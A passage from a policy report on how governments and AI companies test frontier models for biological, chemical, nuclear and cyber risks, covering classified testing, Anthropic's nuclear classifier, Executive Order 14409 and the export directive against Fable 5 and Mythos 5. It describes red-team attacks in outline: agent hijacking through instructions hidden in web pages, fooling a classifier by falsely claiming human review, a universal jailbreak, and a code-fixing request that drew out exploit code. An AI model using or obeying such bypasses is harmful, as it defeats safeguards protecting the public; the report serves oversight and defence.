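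The Norwegian case is limited evidence because making explosives does not involve keeping cells alive, and one success can't show how many people tried and failed. Even so, a government worried about rare but terrible attacks can't ignore a case merely because it is unusual. In Hong and colleagues' study, many beginners learned to grow cells without a teacher, which also gives the argument some support.

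The National Academies and the RAND researchers mostly answered different questions, so a person could accept both conclusions. The National Academies examined whether specialised tools could create a new threat, and found that missing data and laboratory work stood in the way. The RAND researchers asked whether a chatbot could help someone reproduce an old threat, and concluded that written guidance could overcome much of the skill barrier. The remaining dispute is about how much laboratory skill people can learn from text.

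Part of the National Academies' conclusion may already be out of date. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of those viruses worked. The viruses were harmless to people, and the developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data. Still, many scientists had not expected AI to design any working virus so soon.

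The distinction between chatbots and biological tools is also blurring, because an AI agent can now operate the specialised tools for its user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that connecting a model to such tools can make it more capable. It can also let users get help that the model would otherwise have refused. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines this combination, which neither the National Academies nor the RAND researchers had focused on.

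Other researchers doubt that the evidence supports strong conclusions in either direction. Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere and her colleagues reviewed the research on chatbots and biological tools, found it immature and often speculative, and saw no immediate risk from either. Cohere has an interest in that conclusion because it sells AI models, but the largest laboratory trial has since shown how hard it is to get a clear answer.

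### Attempts at a common measure

Test results would be easier to compare if everyone agreed beforehand on what counts as dangerous help. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, proposed a rule for deciding this and tried it on an Amazon model before its release.

In one study, researchers recruited 527 people with limited scientific training to write plans for imaginary attacks. Some had only the internet, some had an AI model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with its help. The researchers then sent the plans to 67 specialists, who did not know which ones had involved AI. Some were scientists, and others knew how terrorists and criminals operate, often from military, intelligence or police work.

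Under the rule, a model provides "material uplift" if it improves at least one of the specialists' scores by 10% or more of the scale. The improvement must be statistically significant and appear both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise one.

The next table shows the results. The last two columns give the specialists' average estimates for plans written with AI. Where the scientists and the security specialists differed, the table uses the lower average.

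| Type of weapon | Material uplift | Plans with expert-level instructions from the model | Chance of delivering the weapon | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 21% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | Not assessed |

The chemical results show that a model can give expert-level instructions without providing uplift. The model often explained chemistry as well as an experienced teacher, but people with access to it did not write scientifically better plans than people with access to the internet. A company that measured only the quality of the model's answers would have warned about all four types of weapon.

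The rule treats a model as safe until the evidence of uplift is strong, but the biological part of the study had fewer than 50 people in each group, so moderate uplift could easily have gone unnoticed. Requiring strong evidence makes sense for a scientist who wants to avoid a false discovery, but a government may be more afraid of missing a real danger. The specialists' estimates are also informed guesses, because nobody could carry out the plans.

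DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with the American testing centre, takes a simpler approach in which every model answers the same questions. Scale tested about 30 models and released the results in October 2026. The models typically got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67%, FedScoop reported. Scale keeps the questions private.

The benchmark also tests judgement. Experts rated how serious the harm from each question could be, and the models' ratings often differed from theirs. Even when a model identified that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered anyway, and it was no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

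DualChem makes it easy to compare models, but a model's score on its own does not measure uplift. The test covers chemistry rather than biology, so a biologist would have to build a similar test for biology. The accuracy figures come from Scale itself, and other testers would need the questions to check the figures.

### What developers conclude about their own models

AI companies sort their models into risk levels and require stronger safeguards at higher levels. At OpenAI, "High" biological capability means a model could meaningfully help someone with basic scientific training create a known threat. "Critical" includes helping an expert create a new and highly dangerous one. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025. It did so as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way. It also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in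 biology in February 2026.

The evidence behind that decision was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on a test of correcting laboratory instructions, below the experts' 54%, but leading models do far better than virologists on a test of practical virology questions. If OpenAI had waited for consistent results across tests, it might have added the safeguards too late.

Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Its 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI earned an average of 64% of the marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable.

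That trial matters because experts may gain more from AI than novices do. They can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. A test of undergraduates may therefore miss the people whom AI would make most dangerous. But the experts in the trial planned on paper, and no published laboratory trial has yet measured how much AI helps experienced biologists.

Amazon's study was more reassuring about biology. After the study found uplift for radiological weapons, the company trained the model to resist requests for help with them and improved its filters. Gupta and colleagues reported that the model no longer crossed the threshold in a second round of tests.

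Outside specialists have confirmed only parts of these conclusions. Amazon's study had the most outside involvement, because specialists from another organisation helped design the rule and independent experts graded the plans. But Amazon employees also co-wrote the study, and no separate team has published a replication.

AISI's tests support the companies' claim that models now know more biology than many experts. However, AISI published only general trends and did not compare named models, so readers cannot use the results to check whether a company chose the right risk level.

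AISI's red team found a way round the safeguards on every system it tested. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took an expert about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The companies are right that their biological safeguards have improved, but a skilled and patient attacker could still have got through.

Companies could make their conclusions easier to check by publishing more about their tests. A group of researchers has proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, including what a test measured and how experts scored it. When they compared companies' reports with the standard in 2025, none met it in full.

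## How secret knowledge is used in testing without being disclosed

A specialist from a nuclear weapons laboratory who reads a chatbot's answer about bomb design may notice that one sentence is both correct and secret. She can't point it out to the company's engineers unless they have clearance, because confirming a secret can reveal as much as stating it. But if she says nothing, the engineers won't know which information to keep out of the model's answers.

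AI companies also have secrets to protect, including their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer knowing. A company may also worry that officials will use a test copy for other purposes. Anthropic has had more reason to worry than most. In March 2026 the Defense Department labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

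### The agreements that give CAISI access

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test their models for national security risks before release. NIST said the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

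NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS panel. The 40 evaluations show how much access CAISI had, but NIST did not say how many were classified, so they don't show how often CAISI used secret knowledge.

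### What happens in a classified test

No government has published a full record of a classified AI test. The best-documented case began in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, started testing Anthropic's Claude models. The general rules for handling secrets help explain what remains unpublished.

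The developer first has to give testers access to the model. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer keeps control of the weights but could read the testers' questions. Those questions may be secret, because asking about a particular material reveals that the material matters. If the model moves to a classified data centre, the questions are safe, but the developer has to trust whoever runs the machines.

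Anthropic chose to have the NNSA test Claude in a top secret environment, and prepared the model for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. Anthropic believed that no advanced AI model had run in such an environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

Only people with security clearance can watch the test. A company can send cleared employees, but they can't tell uncleared colleagues what they saw, so the engineer best able to fix the model may know little about what went wrong.

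During the test, specialists record their questions, the model's answers and their own judgements. Trained reviewers then have to decide what is secret in these records before any of them leave the building. They can't clear an answer just because the model learned each part of it from public sources, since the correct combination may reveal something that no part reveals alone.

How much a developer learns from a test depends on what the reviewers can release. According to NIST, when CAISI and its British counterpart tested AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, the testers could describe the weaknesses they found, and both companies published accounts of the resulting improvements. OpenAI said it had fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. After a classified test, a company might receive only a general warning that its model is too helpful on some subject. It would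 then have to guess what to block, and might block a lot of harmless work to be safe.

Anthropic did not publish what the NNSA found. Both Claude models that Axios named were already available to the public when the NNSA tested them, so other people might have found any dangerous answer before the specialists did.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report on open-weight models, proposes that AI institutes work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies and act as "trusted intermediaries" that turn secret findings into guidance others can use. This only works if the guidance can be vague enough to release but still specific enough to help.

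CAISI has also signed an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit software developer, to study how to run tests when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement*. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets researchers analyse information that they are not allowed to see, ExecutiveGov reported. This suits a fixed set of scored questions better than it suits expert probing, because a specialist has to read one answer before she can think of the next question.

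### The nuclear classifier

The NNSA and Anthropic produced the clearest public example of turning secret knowledge into a safeguard. In August 2025 they announced a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy.

Anthropic described how they built it:

1. NNSA staff tested Claude models in a secure environment for a year.
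2. They used what they learned to write a list of warning signs, worded so that they could lawfully share it with Anthropic's staff.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic adjusted it, and they repeated the process.

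Anthropic could do its part of the work without the NNSA explaining the physics behind a warning sign. The NNSA didn't need to see the conversations of Anthropic's users either, because the test prompts were artificial.

The most sensitive facts probably can't appear on such a list, since including them would reveal them. The classifier may therefore be weakest on the subjects the NNSA most wants to protect. A visible block could also help an attacker, who could vary a question until it was blocked and learn which detail mattered. Anthropic used the classifier to monitor a share of its traffic. Monitoring gives attackers less to learn from if users can't see when the classifier flags them.

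In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, since the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed made up 3.8% of all prompts.

Anthropic used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If the published figures are based on about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless. No false alarms in 80 harmless prompts is a good result, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from zero to about 4.5%.

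Even a rate that low can cause trouble when nearly every conversation is harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that people have 100,000 conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects, and ten are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier, which catches 94.8% of such attempts, would catch about nine of the ten.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations caught | Share of flags that are real |
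|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 or 10 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 or 10 | 9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 or 10 | 1% |
| 4% | 4,000 | 9 or 10 | 0.2% |

Even if a classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless conversations, about 99 out of every 100 people it flagged would be innocent, and someone would have to deal with all those flags.

When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged real users who were only discussing the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool, which had more context because it reviews many flagged conversations together. The company said the classifier worked well on real traffic but published no detection or false-alarm rate for that traffic.

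Members of Anthropic's red team also tested the classifier by accident. They didn't know it was running when they sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This is encouraging, but red team members may write such prompts much as the test's designers did, while a spy who has studied the subject would try to make his questions sound like a student's.

In the published test, Anthropic adjusted the classifier after seeing its mistakes and then tested it again, but it did not say whether the final figures came from prompts it had never used before. If it reused earlier prompts, the figures probably overstate how well the classifier handles new ones. The NNSA could check this by writing a new set of prompts, keeping them secret until the test and reporting only the two error rates.

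Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) says Anthropic and the DOE had worked together for more than a year before the announcement. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, so they might need less time.

### Why biology is harder

American law treats nuclear weapons information differently from almost any other kind. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted as soon as somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a secret document.

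The government tried to enforce the "born secret" rule in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A judge temporarily stopped publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the courts never settled whether the rule is constitutional.

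An AI model trained on millions of public documents could do what Morland did. A company that hired its own physicists to test for this might produce Restricted Data by accident, which is a good reason to let the NNSA run the test.

No similar law covers biology. The government can classify biological research that it owns, controls or pays for if the work bears on national security, and it does classify some work on defence against biological weapons. But if a university scientist discovers how to make a virus more dangerous, the discovery is not automatically classified. American policy since 1985 has been to leave basic research unrestricted wherever possible. The law instead controls who may keep certain pathogens, and people don't need government approval to read about them.

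The NNSA could draw on knowledge that the government had guarded for decades. But biologists publish their methods because other scientists need to repeat the work. Models learn from those publications, and users can find them without a model. Someone writing a list like the NNSA's for biology would have to choose the dangerous parts of a vast public literature, and experts would disagree about many of those choices.

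A list of the most useful papers would itself be dangerous, because it would save an attacker from searching through thousands. Similarly, AISI keeps its biology questions private because publishing them could show attackers where to focus.

False alarms are also a bigger problem in biology. Many students, doctors and vaccine researchers have good reasons to ask about dangerous viruses, and their questions can look just like an attacker's. If people have ten times as many harmless conversations about viruses as about nuclear physics, the same false-alarm rate produces ten times as many false alarms.

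### The dispute over two influenza papers

In 2011 and 2012, scientists and security officials argued over how much biological research to publish. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how influenza might behave in people. H5N1 rarely spread from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

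Both teams wanted to know whether the virus could cause a pandemic, and the American government had helped pay for their work. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but remove the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could only give advice, because the research was not classified. Influenza researchers agreed to pause similar experiments the next month.

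Removing the details created a problem for scientists who monitored bird flu, because they wanted to know which dangerous changes to look for. Many of them worked in countries where the virus was spreading. Officials found no practical way to decide who could see the details, send them abroad lawfully and stop the recipients from passing them on. In February a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by influenza experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

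The board reversed itself in March 2012, after reading revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The revised papers made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died, contrary to what many people had assumed. The board also thought the details might help scientists spot dangerous strains early. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that outcome. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

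Osterholm's side lost partly because it acted too late. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference, and editors, reviewers and colleagues had seen the papers. Results from a university laboratory usually spread long before a security official hears of them, whereas a weapons laboratory can stop a result from leaving the building.

Unlike the board, an AI developer can leave such papers out of a model's training data while scientists continue to read them. That makes the model less helpful to a careless attacker, but someone who finds a paper can paste it into the conversation and ask for an explanation. The developer then has to decide whom to help with public information, much as the board had to decide who should see the details.

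### What outsiders lose when results are secret

AISI published the gaps in Zero Energy's defences so readers could decide how much they mattered. If a classified test had a similar gap, outside scientists could not find it, and the testers might miss it too.

American officials have recently published less. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while it carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources in a *Wall Street Journal* report. The joint British-American assessment of Kimi K3 still came out in July, but in November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

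Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He also praised the NSA's cyber expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, so support for secret testing is compatible with wanting more of the results published.

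The government also finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. Officials then declined to hand over key papers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials have good reason to keep test questions from developers, but that doesn't justify hiding how many times testers run each question or who marks the answers.

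Even without secrecy, some results would be hard to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest published results, partly because the company had used internal testing tools. Governments can at least give a second team access to the model and the questions.

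People with clearance can check each other's work. Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's nuclear weapons designs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar check on the NSA's classified benchmark, with federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assessing the tests independently. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. However, they depend on government contracts, many from the Defense Department, so they might hesitate to tell an important customer that its test was poor.

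## What governments do with the results

The mildest response to a worrying test result is to tell the developer and wait for a fix. American officials can also designate a model as a covered frontier model, a category that comes with a voluntary review before release. In June 2026, they restricted two Anthropic models so tightly that the company switched them off worldwide.

### Private repair

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what they had fixed after tests by CAISI and AISI, the American and British institutes. Much of the public evidence about such fixes dates from then.

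CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document trick an AI agent into obeying an attacker. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in.

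OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. Its engineers knew the product far better than CAISI did, but they had judged each weakness separately. Security specialists routinely combine small weaknesses into one attack.

AISI focused on the safeguards against biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI responded by fixing software, changing how it enforced its policies and training its filters further.

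Both institutes also tested the classifiers that protect Anthropic's Claude models. The testers could fool one version by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the conversation. They also found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic said it redesigned that part of its safeguards because blocking only this jailbreak would have left similar ones working.

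These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to describe and had little reason to mention failed fixes. A second test by the same outside testers would be better evidence. CAISI retested Anthropic's safeguards in June 2026, but only after the government had forced the company to withdraw the models.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials until 1 August 2026 to build a system with these parts:

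1. **A classified benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, develop a secret test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for a covered frontier model.
2. **A decision.** The director of the NSA decides which models exceed the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and defence officials.
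3. **Early access.** A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose organisations that will get the model early, chiefly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
5. **A limit.** Officials may not use section 3 to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

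The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the government's access under the order could begin on 30 January, about two months before the public gets it. Many news reports described the period more simply as the 30 days before public release.

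Only part of the system is voluntary. The NSA can test any model already on sale without its developer's help. Christopher Koopman, who leads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, says in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* that developers can decline the program but not the label.

The label alone imposes no duty on the developer. It can also bring customers, because the order directs CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models for their own defence where appropriate.

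A developer that disagrees with the label has few ways to challenge it. The order provides for no appeal and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The NSA shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers might not know in advance whether a model would exceed the threshold, and that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria.

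Some of this secrecy is avoidable. Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, points out that American export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she proposes a similar public screen for AI, so that developers can predict whether the government will want to review a model. A screen based on computing power would be easy to apply but would miss some dangerous models, because developers can add skills to a model with relatively little extra training. She therefore wants officials to pair it with capability tests.

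The order covers cyber capability but not biology, probably because officials were alarmed by the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The government can still test such a model through CAISI's agreements with developers and the TRAINS panel of agencies, but no official is responsible for deciding when its biological capability is too high.

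### Why 90 days became 30

The government first considered stronger versions of the order. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft asked for 90 days of voluntary access. President Trump rejected that draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way" of America's lead over China.

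David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the longer period, called the change "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also supported the cut, arguing that 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

AISI estimates that the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months, or grows by about 16% in one month and 56% in three. A company that waited 90 days before releasing a model could therefore find that its competitors had already overtaken it. Defenders who needed the model to find flaws in their own software would have to wait too.

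Thirty days is probably enough for most cyber tests. Ten typical GPT-6 Astra runs on Zero Energy would take about 18 days one after another, and testers can do several at once. But a laboratory trial like the one in Boston takes eight weeks. If a government extended the order to biology, it would have to allow more time or rely on written tests, despite their weaknesses.

The review period also has to cover repairs. If testers find a serious flaw on day 25, the developer has five days to fix it and the testers have no time to check the repair. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks, and that the voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

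### The clearinghouse and the companion memorandum

When AI models find thousands of software flaws, several companies may scan the same program and report the same flaw, and the program's few maintainers may struggle to decide what to repair first. The order told the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" by 2 July. The clearinghouse would work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and help distribute the fixes.

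Repairing flaws may protect more people than a decision about any single model, because no attacker can use a repaired flaw, even with a foreign model. But a central list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a hostile state. The Congressional Research Service warned that the list could be stolen, and noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money to run the clearinghouse in the next financial year. Companies also worry that a court might later order them to hand over records of flaws they knew about, a risk Ropes & Gray pointed out.

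On 5 June, three days after the order, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which promotes the government's own use of the same models. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs officials to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals" and to adopt only systems designed to be reliable and controllable. It also directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help AI companies protect their data centres and technology, which could include joint testing.

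The NSA judges how dangerous a model is, helps protect the developer from spies, and may want to use the model in its own work. These roles can support each other, because an agency that uses a model every day learns what the model can do. They also give the NSA a reason to care which developers succeed.

### The August framework and who has joined

The White House said on 3 August that the AI framework was complete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said the government was also talking to "many more" companies. Staff explained the framework to invited companies the next day, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies left out of the meeting did not know what the framework contained.

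The benchmark and the threshold are classified under the order. The framework is unclassified, but the White House chose not to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported on 13 October that the public still could not read it.

What outsiders know therefore comes from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, described several reported terms:

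- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but a source familiar with the briefing said it clearly defines neither condition.
- Developers submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review them.
- During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access records, and the company's own employees have limited access.

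Testing a nearly finished model gives results that match what the public will get, but it leaves less time for repairs. Limiting employees' access reduces the risk that someone inside the company misuses or steals the model. But the engineers who repair flaws still need to use the model, and it is unclear from the leaks how the framework provides for that.

Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. A Chinese company would be unlikely to hand an unreleased model to American intelligence, and CAISI can download it once it is public. But excluding American open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds, because developers cannot recall the copies after release. Some makers of open models disliked the exclusion because they feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

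Nolan reported that the companies at the 4 August meeting agreed to the arrangement. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Neither account shows how many have since submitted a model. DiMolfetta reported that in late August the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

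The same official said the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, which is more than the early access to covered models that the order describes. Broader access would help because the agency can't know whether a model exceeds the threshold until somebody has tested it. But the order gives the agency no power to demand a model, and a company can refuse to hand one over before release.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework's tests as assessments of offensive cyber capability, so the finished system, like the order, seems to leave biology out.

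### A request that OpenAI accepted

Before the framework existed, a government request had already been enough to change a company's release plans. OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" for customers. On 8 July Axios reported that the government had cleared a broad launch.

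OpenAI could legally have refused, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the choice was not really free, because the government had restricted Anthropic's newest models two weeks earlier. The Center opposes much of what the Trump administration does, but some supporters of light regulation reached a similar conclusion, including Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who described a "de facto licensing regime".

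The evidence for pressure is circumstantial. OpenAI said the request was part of its regular contact with the government, and a company might accept a short delay to avoid the embarrassment of serious misuse. But even a willing developer could not tell how long the delay would last. De Mooy found that officials had never defined when the review began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended. She proposes that a developer be free to release its model when the review period ends unless officials invoke a specific law and explain why.

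### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong filters against hacking requests and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

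The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The ban's wording covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and would also have covered the British testers at AISI who had helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5 before its release.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known time the United States has used export controls against a specific advanced AI model on national security grounds. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software lost access to it without warning, although Anthropic's older models still worked.

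#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule. Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the legal case at least "facially plausible".

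The letter rested on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A provision of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

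The military intelligence provision did not match Lutnick's order well. The Harvard Law Review noted that the provision concerns particular uses by people from a defined set of countries, whereas the order applied to every foreign national, including people from close allies. It is also debatable whether a company exports a model when customers query it over the internet but never receive a copy.

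Members of Congress challenged the procedure within a week. They asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether officials had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the law requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. They also asked what facts supported the claim about military intelligence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

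#### The evidence and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick's letter referred to possible use of Anthropic's models by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The letter gave no details to support this concern. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

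The evidence turned out to come from researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any problems in it.

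Anthropic's main objection was that Fable 5 gave attackers no uplift, meaning nothing they could not get elsewhere. Its staff gave the same problems to less capable models, and reported in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model they tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also argued that if the government recalled models over such narrow findings, no company could release an advanced model.

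This is a good argument about the flaws in Amazon's report, though Anthropic ran the tests itself. It is weaker about the safeguards in general, because a method that works on easy problems might also work on hard ones that only Fable 5 could solve. Anthropic said the method exposed none of the model's special abilities. The government published nothing that would let an outsider decide who was right.

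Before the launch, American officials, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon's finding does not contradict this, because its method worked only for a narrow kind of request. But officials had no agreed way to tell a narrow bypass from a serious one.

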